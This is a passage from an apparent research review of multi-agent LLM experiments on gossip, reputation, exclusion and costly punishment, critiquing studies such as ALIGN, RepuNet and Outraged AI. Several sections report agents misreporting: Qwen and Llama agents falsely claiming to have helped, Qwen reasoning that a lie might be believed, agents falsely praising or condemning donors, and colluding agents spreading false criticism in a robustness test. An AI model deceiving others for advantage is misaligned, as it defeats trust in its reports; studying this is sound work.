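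The most realistic test was a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save money by supplying poor goods, and buyers could post public reviews. Buyers could also choose customized purchases, which cost more and left them more exposed to poor quality. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 percent and the share of customized purchases from 8 to 95 percent. With o4-mini, sellers supplied high-quality goods about 82 percent of the time with or without reviews, but reviews made buyers more trusting, and customized purchases rose from 27 to 72 percent. GPT-4o mini, the most generous model in the donor game, gained nothing overall from reviews.

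*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from tests of six models, including models from Google's Gemini 3 family. When players met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's past interactions, but no gossip, they cooperated much less than when the same players met repeatedly. Part of the contrast with ALIGN may come from the payoffs. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so future payoffs have to count for much more than in ALIGN to make cooperation worthwhile. The players also had to draw their own conclusions from the record, whereas ALIGN's agents received a verdict with each report. The comparison does not show which of these differences matters, but it is a reason not to expect ALIGN's figures from every system that shows agents one another's histories.

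### Who criticises free riders

Most models praised donors that helped, but they differed more when a donor refused. In the donor game, the reasoning models mostly criticized refusals, while the chat models mostly wrote neutral messages. The difference was much smaller in the game with simultaneous choices, where reasoning models used a negative tone for 42.6 percent of defections and chat models for 38.2 percent. Both groups therefore responded to most defections in that game without a negative tone. Wei and colleagues likewise describe current models as overly forgiving when they judge reputations.

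A mild tone may not matter much if the message is accurate. Future donors can still learn from a neutral report that somebody refused to help, and the chat mode of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 94 percent cooperation. Some reports were false, though nobody had asked the models to lie. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. In another, Qwen condemned a donor that had helped and advised future agents to withhold cooperation from it. The accused donor had no way to clear its name. These false reports were evidently too rare, or had too little influence, to destroy cooperation in most groups.

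### Free riders and liars

Zhu and colleagues then added agents designed to exploit the group. The first was a greedy agent that always refused to help and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. The group ostracized the greedy agent without a vote or central authority, and lost only the help it had given that agent before the agent's reputation spread.

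In a harder test, two colluding agents always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of the honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to cross-checking, in which agents compare public messages with their own experience. Because no pair meets twice, an agent has no first-hand knowledge of its current partner, but it can still identify a liar from false criticism of itself or of an agent that once helped it.

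This is encouraging, but the attack was fairly mild. If the usual rules applied, the two attackers met only once, so they had little chance to vouch for each other. They also refused to help anyone, which gave honest recipients plenty to report. An attacker that helped most partners and lied about only one rival would be much harder to spot. The test also measures the gap between the two sides, so a group could pass it while losing much of its own cooperation.

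The third change, which let donors publish their own account of what they had done alongside the recipient's, was the most damaging. The next table compares it with ordinary gossip and with two versions that limited the recipient's gossip to a 1 or a 0. None of the games had a known end, and all used a discount factor of 0.99.

| Percentage of encounters in which the donor helped | Recipient writes a message | Donor also reports | Recipient sends 1 or 0, agreed meaning | Recipient sends 1 or 0, no agreed meaning |
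|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 92 | 100 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 73 | 100 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 15 | 81 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 71 | 47 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 94 | 99 | 20 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 22 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 0 | 36 | 19 |

When donors could report on their own actions, five models still cooperated at least 71 percent of the time and reported truthfully at least 88 percent of the time. Cooperation collapsed in the other three models. Qwen never helped and reported truthfully in 36 percent of cases. Llama helped in 15 percent of cases and reported truthfully in the same share, so it probably claimed to have helped almost every time.

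In one of its explanations, Qwen reasoned that the recipient would contradict its false claim, but that future agents might not know whom to believe so early in the game. Lying did not help, because all the agents in a group ran on the same model, so they all refused one another and earned nothing. Zhu and colleagues present the overall result as a sign of robustness. The three failures are probably more important to a designer, since letting the accused reply was enough to cause them. Self-reports need to be checked, or given less weight than the other side's account.

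### What words add

The two right-hand columns of the table suggest that gossip works partly because agents agree on what the signals mean. When agents had no agreed meaning for 1 and 0, cooperation fell sharply in five of the eight models. One o4-mini donor explained that it refused because nobody had established what the signals meant, so a good one might not benefit it. When Zhu and colleagues told all the agents that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, o4-mini's cooperation rose from 20 to 99 percent.

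Zhu and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that binary signals cannot fully replace open-ended gossip. They base it on four models that still did worse with agreed signals than with words, but with five runs per condition, none of the four differences is much larger than its standard error, and DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat did slightly better with signals. Words seem to help mostly because agents already know what they mean, and a designer can explain what a 1 and a 0 mean in a single sentence. Words should matter more where conduct is harder to describe than a choice between helping and refusing.

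The same test separates two effects of gossip. Donors learn about their partners, and they also learn that they are on record themselves, which could affect their behavior on its own. GPT-4o mini and both modes of DeepSeek-V3.1 helped in more than 80 percent of encounters even when the signals had no agreed meaning, so a visible mark of any kind may have been nearly enough to get them to help. It clearly was not enough for o4-mini and the other four.

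Zhu and colleagues removed other parts of the system. Without the explanation of equilibria, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini always cooperated and Gemini's cooperation rose from 60 to 91 percent, although Llama's fell from 94 to 58 percent. This hint about game theory therefore does not explain the main result. Without the agents' notes to themselves, Kimi and Qwen never cooperated, while the other six models helped in at least 97 percent of encounters. A system built on one of the weaker models may depend on such details, so its designer would have to test for them.

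### From nine agents to a larger system

With only nine agents making four donations each, everyone can read the whole log, and a free rider soon runs out of partners who have not heard about it. In a large population, the log would no longer fit in a prompt. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing it outside the model and retrieving only the messages about the current partner, as review sites do. That would work for looking up a partner, but it would make accusations harder to cross-check, because an agent could no longer see what else the accuser had written. The promise of indefinite play would also need testing, because the experimenters stopped every game after 36 encounters, and a group in which no pair meets twice must eventually run out of partners.

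Another way to deal with size is to limit how far gossip travels. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, studied this with simple learning agents that exchange numerical opinions instead of words. In a commons game, ten agents collected apples from a shared field and could temporarily knock one another out of play. Without reputations, the agents learned to strip the field, and the average harvest fell to about 50 apples per agent. With reputations it rose above 110, and it was highest when every opinion reached everyone. Wide gossip also helped the agents direct their attacks at those with bad reputations. But it made the harvest less equal, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation faced attack wherever it went and had little chance to recover. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gains without this loss of equality.

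In a second game, where agents soon observed most of the group directly, how far gossip spread made hardly any difference. Both results assume that agents pass on their opinions truthfully. Wu and Silva also rewarded agents directly for having a good reputation, so agents benefited from one even if nobody acted on it. The improvement over agents without reputations is partly due to this reward.

Public, permanent gossip also makes mistakes more harmful. In the strategy behind ALIGN's equilibrium, a single report of a refusal permanently ends all help, even if the report is false. The lay summary of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* calls for safeguards against false gossip, unfair exclusion and misuse.

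A more basic limit is that agents in ALIGN give up nothing by gossiping. In the equilibrium argument, the recipient's message does not affect its own payoff, so the recipient has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. If writing a report reduced that payoff even slightly, a self-interested recipient would do better to stay silent. It would then be a second-order free rider, relying on others to warn the group. Real agents use compute for every word they generate, and may also face retaliation. ALIGN's agents had to send a message, so the experiments do not show whether they would have volunteered one.

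### Learning to gossip without language

ALIGN's agents also start with an advantage, because their models have learned from human writing what praise and criticism mean and how people respond to them. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, May 2026) studies an agent without this knowledge. The agent joins a donor game among agents with fixed strategies and at first behaves randomly. Its gossip is a number between 0 and 1 with no preset meaning, and its only reward is its payoff in the game.

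The agent first builds predictive models of the others from their public behavior. It then uses these to calculate how a small change in its own generosity, or in the scores it gives, would affect reputations, how the others treat it, and its payoff. It adjusts its behavior in whichever direction raises its payoff, and repeats the process. In a group with one agent that cooperated according to reputation and one that always defected, it earned 99 percent of the reference payoff for full cooperation. Standard learning methods, which have to discover these long chains of effects by trial and error, settled on almost never helping. The result shows that an agent can learn to fit into a community that already responds to reputations, but not that a group of such agents would create one.

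When each pair met only once, as in ALIGN, the payoff fell to 79 percent of the reference. The agent still chose whom to help, but it gave every donor the same score, so its gossip carried no information. This was probably because a score for somebody it would never meet again barely affected its own payoff. The language models in ALIGN had just as little to gain from informative gossip, but most of them produced it anyway, presumably because of what they had learned from human writing and the instructions in their prompts.

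## Private gossip, choice of partners and exclusion

In ALIGN, every message reaches every agent. Most real agents would tell only a few others and could partly choose whom they deal with next. Pires and colleagues place gossip on a scale from none, where reputations are private and observers disagree most, to unlimited, where all observers agree. Agents that gossip to chosen listeners fall somewhere between, so the same agent can have a good reputation with some partners and a bad one with others.

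Agents that can choose their partners can also exclude an agent instead of fining it. Unlike a fine, which ends once it is paid, exclusion lasts until somebody lets the agent back in.

### How agents gossip and cut ties in RepuNet

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) built RepuNet, a system in which language models make these decisions themselves. Each agent keeps its own record of its ties and the reputations it has formed. A tie from A to B means that A is willing to deal with B again, and A can cut it without B's consent.

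After agent A deals with agent B, A writes a short description of B's reputation and scores it based on B's trustworthiness, willingness to cooperate and competence. It does the same for its own reputation, estimating how others now see it. It also decides whether to form or keep a tie with B. If A is satisfied or dissatisfied enough with B's behavior to gossip, it picks a listener, C, from its network, using the reputations it has stored.

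C summarizes the gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, considering A's reputation and how much earlier gossip C found unreliable. C then updates its opinion of B and, if it already has a tie to B, decides whether to keep it. C cannot form a tie with B if the two have never met, however good the report, so gossip can end B's existing ties but cannot directly create new ones.

Ren and colleagues let the model judge what B's action implies about B, rather than prescribing an assessment rule such as Stern Judging. RepuNet's assessments therefore depend on the model's existing tendencies.

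### Three tests of RepuNet

The main experiments ran each of three scenarios five times with 20 GPT-4o mini agents, which started without ties. The first scenario was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary program to save electricity, and could change their minds after every five rounds of conversation. In the third, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, its money doubled, and the trustee then kept or broke the agreement.

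| Percentage cooperating, average of the last five rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity program | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, RepuNet also raised cooperation from 10 to 95 percent with Qwen3 Plus and from 25 to 95 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

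Reputations account for nearly all of the improvement. Adding gossip raised cooperation by only 2 to 4 points, about as much as the margins of error. Cooperation had little room left to rise, and agents that choose their partners soon know them from direct experience.

The content of the gossip may be another reason. Ren and colleagues used a sentiment classifier on the messages in the electricity scenario and found that about 90 percent were positive. Hearsay in RepuNet can end ties but not create them, so most of these messages could do little to change the network. Ren and colleagues contrast this preference for good news with human gossip. However, 85 percent of agents were taking part in the electricity program by the end, so even unbiased agents would have had mostly good things to report.

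Ren and colleagues also mapped the network in one run of each scenario. Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters, while exploiters had few ties. Without RepuNet, agents in the electricity scenario formed ties indiscriminately, and the investment network broke up as trustees went back on their agreements. The maps are only examples, but across all five runs, agents that cooperated more also had better reputations.

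### Whether the altruists explain the result

The high cooperation in RepuNet might seem to come from the prompts, because Ren and colleagues described ten of the agents as altruistic and the other ten as self-interested. In the electricity scenario, they came close to telling the agents what to choose, describing one altruist as eager to explore joining the program and the self-interested agents as reluctant to join anything that required sacrifices.

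The participation rates rule out the simplest form of this objection. Without RepuNet, only 19 percent of the same agents took part, so most of the altruists stayed out. With it, 85 percent took part, so even if all ten altruists joined, about seven of the ten self-interested agents must have joined too.

Altruists may still be needed to start cooperation, because a group in which nobody cooperates has no good reputations to reward. Ren and colleagues did not report results for a group made up only of self-interested agents. Zhu and colleagues got such groups to cooperate in ALIGN, but they made gossip public and warned donors that every future agent could read the record.

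*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) offers a useful standard for such cases. Its September 2026 version audits 576 simulations of social behavior and finds that about half of the prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. Assigning selfish characters is legitimate in a study of how selfish agents behave, but not in a study of how agents behave in general. By that standard, RepuNet is decent evidence about how a mixed group responds to reputations, but poor evidence about how cooperative GPT-4o mini is by default.

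A more serious doubt arises because agents in RepuNet rate their own trustworthiness and willingness to cooperate after each encounter, which may remind them to behave well even if nobody would ever drop them. Ren and colleagues removed self-ratings and ratings of others together, so their results cannot separate the effect of this reminder from the effect of the risk of losing partners. An experiment in which agents rate themselves but a program assigns their partners would separate the two.

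### Whether agents reform when others avoid them

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) followed the effects of partner choice more closely. Twelve agents running on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B played a public-goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. After each round, they rated their groupmates from −1 to 1. The ratings strengthened or weakened the ties between agents, which the program used to form the next groups.

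Agents that gave less than their groupmates received worse ratings and had weaker ties, and new groups were less likely to form around them. But they barely changed their behavior. The estimated correction in their next contribution was 0.07, which was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. When agents could discuss what to do before contributing, the correction was 0.39 larger.

One possible reason is that agents did not realize they were losing partners. The prompt for the contribution decision had entries for the current group, the discussion and earlier rounds, but no separate entry for the ratings an agent had received. In RepuNet, by contrast, agents had to work out how others saw them. It is probably worth showing agents how others rate them if they are supposed to respond to the threat of exclusion.

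Exclusion was also unlikely, and affected fewer than 1 percent of agents. Ties started at 1, the worst rating lowered a tie by 0.8, and the program excluded an agent only if its incoming ties averaged less than 0.15. Even if each of the other 11 agents gave it the worst rating once, its average would still be 0.2.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) let eight agents keep, drop and add ties without any gossip. Groups running on Mistral or Llama 3 cooperated in at least 86 percent of decisions and gained ties, while groups running on Gemma 3 cooperated much less and lost ties. The study did not include a fixed network for comparison, so the freedom to leave may not have caused any of the cooperation.

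Agents outside these games also seem to withdraw fairly readily. *MoltNet* (2026) analyses a month of activity by 148,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies, but agents rarely escalated disputes with one another and tended to disengage instead.

### Whether agents trust those who punish

An agent that chooses its partners needs some sign of who is trustworthy, and willingness to punish on someone else's behalf could be one. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o agents, following an experiment on people by Jordan and colleagues (2016).

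In the first stage, an agent, the observer, watches a player with $10 give nothing to another player. The observer can pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. In the second stage, a new agent, the chooser, learns whether the observer punished and decides how much of its money to send to the observer. The experimenter triples that amount, and the observer decides how much to return.

Cross and colleagues started with a basic agent that summarized what it had seen and assessed the situation. All of these agents punished, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. The researchers then gave the agents personas with different backgrounds and personalities, after which some punished and others didn't. The choosers still ignored punishment until the researchers also had them consider what kind of person their partner was and how that partner might respond.

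| Average percentage of the available money | People | Agents with personas only | Agents with personas that also consider their partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5 | 48.0 | 41.0 |
| Returned by punishers | 45.3 | 59.0 | 55.0 |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 |

In the final design, agents matched people in both respects. Choosers trusted punishers more, and punishers returned more money. However, the extra trust was only about half as large as in people, and the amounts agents sent varied far less. The second match is also less impressive than it looks, because each persona included a tendency to cooperate that applied in both stages. An agent with a generous persona could be expected to punish selfishness and return more money.

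Cross and colleagues then told some observers that their decision would stay private. The share that punished fell from 64.8 to 48.9 percent. The researchers attribute the 16-point difference to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to intrinsic motives. This explanation is still an untested prediction about people, but the result at least suggests that many GPT-4o agents will punish without an audience when their personas incline them to.

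### Excluding a member by vote

The second study in the paper recreated Feinberg, Willer and Schultz's experiment on gossip and ostracism. Agents played a public-goods game in groups of four, with 10 points each per round, a multiplier of 2 and new partners every round. They played six rounds under each of three conditions. In the basic game, they could only contribute. In the gossip condition, they could also send an anonymous note about a groupmate to that agent's next partners. In the third condition, they could also vote to exclude someone after reading the notes. Two votes excluded the target for one round, in which it earned nothing and the other three played with a multiplier of 1.5.

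Under these rules, the others lose no points by voting out a complete free rider. If three agents give 10 points each and the fourth gives none, the contributors end with 15 each and the free rider with 25. If they exclude it, they still end with 15 each, because the smaller multiplier offsets the smaller group. In the fining game, by contrast, a punisher gives up points of its own, so it would rather leave the punishing to somebody else.

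Cross and colleagues compared several agent designs with the human results:

| Average points contributed over six rounds, out of 60 | Basic game | Gossip | Gossip and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.5 | 29.8 | 42.9 |
| Agents with personas that consider other players | 27.4 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| The same, also reflecting on strategy | 12.5 | 30.4 | 35.8 |
| The same, reflecting on emotions instead | 29.1 | 36.8 | 34.6 |

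Gossip raised contributions in all three agent designs, but only the agents that reflected on strategy contributed significantly more when they could also exclude others. These agents matched five of the six human patterns Cross and colleagues looked for, including contributions that fell over time in the basic game and rose when exclusion was possible. The exception was the gossip condition, where people's contributions declined and the agents' stayed flat. When agents did not consider other players, the three conditions hardly differed.

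The agents also responded more to gossip and less to exclusion than people did. Gossip added 12 points for people and 18 for the agents, while exclusion added a further 13 for people and 5 for the agents. A designer who relied on the human result would overestimate the effect of the exclusion vote on agents.

The prompts also partly explain the match with the human data. For the strategy component, Cross and colleagues told agents to focus on "selfishly maximizing" their earnings and asked whether, given their condition, they should become more or less cooperative as the rounds went on. This comes close to asking for the trends that the study was meant to reproduce. They also chose this design after seeing which versions fitted the human data, although it later reproduced the main results of the punishment study as well.

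GPT-4o may also have known the human results, since both experiments were published years before its release. *The PIMMUR Principles* tested six newer models on prompts from public-goods and commons simulations, and the models identified the simulations' purpose in about 91 percent of cases.

Finally, Cross and colleagues added an open discussion before each round. Average contributions rose from 35.8 to 38.2 points, with the largest gain in the first round, before agents had received any gossip. As in the experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues, discussion helped where the power to exclude had left room for improvement.

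### When opinions settle and when they split

Wu and Silva studied simple learning agents that change neighbors as they play. Each agent scores the behavior it sees, then replaces its opinion with the average opinion of all agents within a set distance. If that distance covers everyone, all opinions agree after one step. If it is zero, each agent keeps its own opinion. At distances in between, neighbors agree with one another but may disagree with agents farther away until movement brings them together. Repeated averaging can lead agents to agree on a wrong opinion.

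Agents that witness the same defection can also judge it differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents played at tables of five that changed every round. Agents that had cooperated marked down any tablemate that defected, while those that had defected recorded nothing against other defectors. A single defection could therefore damage an agent's reputation with only half of its table.

These differences did not prevent cooperation. Agents cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds with reputations and almost never without them. When agents shared their opinions with everyone, cooperation developed slightly more slowly and results varied most between runs. In the commons game, where agents mainly saw those nearby, how sustainably they harvested instead varied much more when they kept their opinions to themselves. Gossip probably steadies a group most when its members see little of the group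 directly. Wu and Silva measured behavior and did not report how far opinions diverged, so this explanation is tentative.

### How exclusion goes wrong

One agent's negative opinion can turn a whole group against another agent. In Wu and Silva's commons game, all opinions start at zero. If one agent sees a newcomer take one of the last two apples in view, it forms a negative opinion of the newcomer. When opinions reach everyone, the average opinion of the newcomer becomes slightly negative, so every agent sees the newcomer as disreputable and can knock it out of play without harming its own reputation. Even an agent that has just arrived and done nothing wrong can be judged badly, because an agent that sees no apples lowers its opinion of everyone in view.

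Requiring two votes gives limited protection in the game that Cross and colleagues used, because one anonymous note can reach all of the target's next partners, so both votes may rest on one agent's claim. RepuNet's credibility ratings help against known liars, but not against a false report from an agent with a good reputation. Neither system has a formal report that the accused agent could answer.

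*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Agents combine their own evidence with what others tell them so that hearsay can adjust a first-hand opinion but not overwhelm it. This protects an agent from losing partners who know it well, but does much less for a newcomer, about whom nobody has first-hand evidence.

An excluded agent may also be unable to return. In RepuNet, a former partner can form a new tie with the agent only after they meet directly again, and cutting the tie makes that less likely. Favorable gossip can improve the agent's reputation but cannot restore the tie. In the system that Muralidharan and colleagues used, an agent needs four of the best ratings to undo one of the worst, but an excluded agent cannot earn them because the program never places it in a group again. Permanent exclusion also loses agents that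 would have reformed, as excluded people did in the experiment by Feinberg and colleagues.

Mistaken exclusions also hurt the remaining members. With the payoffs in the voting game, each of them loses half of what the excluded agent would have contributed. If they exclude an agent that would have given all 10 points, their own earnings fall from 20 to 15 each, and the total for all four falls from 80 to 45. Even an agent that gives only 6 points adds 3 points a round to each of the others' earnings, so they gain from excluding it only if it gives more on its return or if the threat keeps others contributing. A fixed term of exclusion, such as the single round in this game, limits the loss and gives the agent a chance to show that it has changed.

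## Whether an uninvolved agent will pay to punish

In third-party punishment, an agent pays to punish an offence that did not affect it. GPT-4o agents without personas always did so in the experiment by Cross and colleagues. Other researchers gave similar choices to 12 models released in 2025 or earlier, and most also punished readily. The main difference from people is that the size of the offence and the price of punishing affect these models' decisions much less.

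### The judge's decision

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which one player divides 30 points with another, who has to accept. The split ranges from 15–15 to 20–10 in the divider's favor. An observer with 10 points of its own can accept the split or pay a price of 0 to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The receiver keeps its share either way. Each observer judged all 60 combinations of six splits and ten prices, with a new pair of players every time.

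Neither the observer nor the receiver gains points from the punishment, so a selfish observer would never pay for it. The penalty can also be far larger than the offence. If the divider keeps 16 points, one more than half, and the observer pays 9 to punish, the divider ends with nothing, the observer with 1 point and the receiver with 14. The total for all three falls from 40 to 15.

In June and July 2025, Liu and colleagues ran 1,017 agents on each of two chat models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3) and two reasoning models (o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1). Each agent's prompt described one of 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults who had played the same game, including the person's age, gender and scores on psychological tests such as sensitivity to injustice. The people earned 0.01 yuan per point, so even the highest price was less than a tenth of a yuan, while the agents' points were only numbers in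 a prompt.

*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same task. Over 60 rounds, a divider offered between $10 and $15 out of $30. A judge who accepted earned a $10 fee, and a judge who punished gave up between $0 and $10 of that fee to cancel the divider's earnings. The researchers compared 104 people with agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

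### How unfair a split has to be

The people in the study by Liu and colleagues punished more as the splits became less equal. Their odds of punishing fell by 63 percent when the receiver got about 1.7 points more. The models' punishment rates, by contrast, jumped between the equal split and 16 to 14, where the divider kept only one point more than half, then stayed high and roughly level up to 20 to 10.

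Zhou and colleagues found a similar threshold in the two GPT models, which reliably punished unfair splits but not equal ones. They punished the most unfair splits even more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 often punished any unfair split. Llama 3 8B also punished often but distinguished less between degrees of unfairness, and Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished at all. In an earlier version of the paper, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025), 54 people punished about as often overall as the GPT models did, and DeepSeek-V3 punished much more often.

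Part of this threshold may come from the judge's instructions, which said that an offer of exactly $15 might indicate a fair distribution and that other allocations were "not absolutely fair". Taken literally, this gives a model some reason to treat an offer of $14 like one of $10. But people read the same instructions and still punished small offences less, so the wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

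A threshold can also encourage worse offences. If the penalty is the same for keeping $16 as for keeping $20, a divider that has decided to cheat may as well take the larger amount.

### What the price changes

Each increase of about 3 points in the price of punishing cut people's odds of punishing by 55 percent. The models punished more often than people and generally responded less to the price.

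| | Odds of punishing, relative to people | Influence of price | Influence of stated emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 11.7 | −0.23 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.9 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | Unclear | −0.09 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (chat) | 34.8 | +0.14 | 0.08 |

If half of people would punish in a given case, an odds ratio of 11.7 corresponds to a punishment rate of about 92 percent, and an odds ratio of 44.9 to about 98 percent. The two published figures for DeepSeek-V3 are inconsistent, but both show it punishing more often than people do.

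Liu and colleagues produced the other two columns by training a separate program to predict each decision from the split, the price and the observer's stated emotion, then estimating how much each factor changed the prediction. A negative number means that a higher price discouraged punishment. This effect was strongest in people. GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose, which probably means that it did not handle the price properly.

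These figures don't show how the models would behave on a tight budget. The price can have had little effect on a model that punished almost every unfair split, and the observer could always afford to pay it. Zhou and colleagues also didn't give the model a goal, so it had no instruction to keep its $10. A model told to maximize its earnings might well respond more to the price.

The finding is best supported for DeepSeek-V3, which largely ignored the price of punishing in both studies. The studies disagree about GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues found it among the models closest to people, while Liu and colleagues found it the furthest from people of the four models they tested. The agents' profiles or the exact wording of the prompts are more likely causes than randomness in the models' answers, because the earlier version of Zhou and colleagues' paper used the same temperature setting as Liu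 and colleagues and still found GPT-3.5 close to people. Either way, a designer should measure price sensitivity with the prompt that the agents will use.

### Asking a model how it feels

Liu and colleagues also asked each observer to rate how pleasant its feelings were, from −100 to 100, and how intense, both after seeing the split and after deciding. All four models rated their feelings about unfair splits more negatively than people did, by 19 to 48 points. After controlling for the price of punishing, pleasantness was also much more strongly correlated with punishing in three of the models (−0.73 in o3-mini, −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 in DeepSeek-V3) than in people (−0.19). These three models also gave more positive ratings after punishing than after accepting an unfair split.

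To test whether rating feelings affected the decisions, the researchers ran the task again without asking for ratings. Asking for them roughly doubled the odds of punishing in people and o3-mini, and multiplied the odds by about 5 in DeepSeek-R1, about 11 in DeepSeek-V3 and more than 100 in GPT-3.5. The effects in people and models are not directly comparable, because the 76 people in this comparison judged much more lopsided splits than the models did, with the receiver getting at most 23 percent of the money. Another group of people solved simple sums instead of rating their feelings, and this did not make them punish more, but the researchers did not run this control on the models.

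The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that asking a model about feelings changes what it does, but not that the model has feelings. They suggest that the models' decisions may come from an intermediate emotional state, and argue that the experiment rules out patterns in the training text as the explanation. It does not rule them out, because a model trained on human writing could easily learn that people who say they are angry often go on to punish somebody. Once the model has written down a strongly negative rating, punishing is the natural continuation. The wording of the question also implies that the split is something to be upset about.

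The influence figures in the table have a similar problem. The models' game prompt contained both the split and the price, so a model's rating could already reflect the price, or even the decision it was about to make. This would make emotion look more important and the price less so. It could also explain why the link from unfairness through emotion to punishment grew stronger at higher prices in the reasoning models but weaker in people. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that emotion is decisive when punishing is expensive, but a model about to make an expensive choice could equally be writing a rating that justifies it. The evidence for the weaker response to price does not depend on the ratings alone, though, because the same pattern appears when punishment rates are compared directly across prices.

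Emotion in the description of a case can also affect a model's judgment. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotion to descriptions of moral situations. Models judged the conduct more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative, and the shift was sometimes large enough to reverse the verdict. They found no such systematic shift in people. A designer who wants restrained enforcement should therefore avoid asking the judge how it feels, and could have a program reduce an angry complaint to the facts before the judge sees it.

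### Whether reasoning makes a model less willing

The reasoning models in Liu and colleagues' study responded more to the price than the chat models did, but they still punished far more than people did. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of models from five families more directly. It used one third-party task and one in which the model was the victim.

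In the third-party task, everyone starts with 100 points. Participant B takes points from participant C, so that B gains 30 and C loses 50. The model can then pay 6 points to remove 30 from B, or do nothing. In the second-party task, the model has given 50 points to its partner, who received double that amount and returned nothing. The model can again pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. Li and Shirado ran each task 100 times per model.

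| Percentage of runs in which the model punished | Second party, no reasoning | Second party, reasoning | Third party, no reasoning | Third party, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 13 | 4 | 98 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 74 | 100 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 90 | 79 | 95 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 92 | 74 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 96 | 57 | 100 | 59 |

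All five reasoning versions punished less when they were the victim. As bystanders, three punished much less and two slightly more. The cleanest comparisons are for Claude and Qwen3, because the same model ran with its thinking mode off and on. Reasoning cut Qwen3's third-party punishment from 100 to 59 percent but left Claude's at or near 100. A designer therefore can't assume that a reasoning model will be either reluctant or willing to punish as a bystander.

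Li and Shirado interpret less punishment as individual rationality overriding norm enforcement. But the fines in their tasks were too small to leave either offender worse off. In the second-party task, the partner gained 50 points by keeping its money, so a fine of 30 left it 20 points ahead. In the third-party task, the fine took back exactly what B had gained and returned nothing to C. A model that worked this out could reasonably keep its 6 points even if it cared about the group. Repeating the tasks with a larger fine would help to distinguish selfishness from doubt that punishment would achieve anything.

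GPT-4o punished in 98 percent of third-party runs and only 13 percent of second-party ones, but the offences differed as well as the victims, so the gap does not establish that it defends others more readily than itself. The partner in the second-party task merely kept its own money, while B in the third-party task took somebody else's and destroyed part of it. Punishing was always Option A in the example prompts that Li and Shirado published, so a habit of choosing the first option could also have raised some of the rates, though clearly not GPT-4o's 13 percent. Because each task used only one offence and one price for punishing, the results cannot show whether reasoning makes models more sensitive to either.

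### From one judge to a group

A model that punishes 98 percent of the time in a task like this may still police a group poorly. The offender in these tasks cannot retaliate, whereas people in the public-goods experiment by Herrmann and colleagues often seemed to take revenge for being fined. In the two 60-round tasks, the judge also received 10 points or dollars every round, so punishing one offender never prevented it from punishing the next. It could not earn the trust that punishers sometimes gain, because no later partner learned what it had done.

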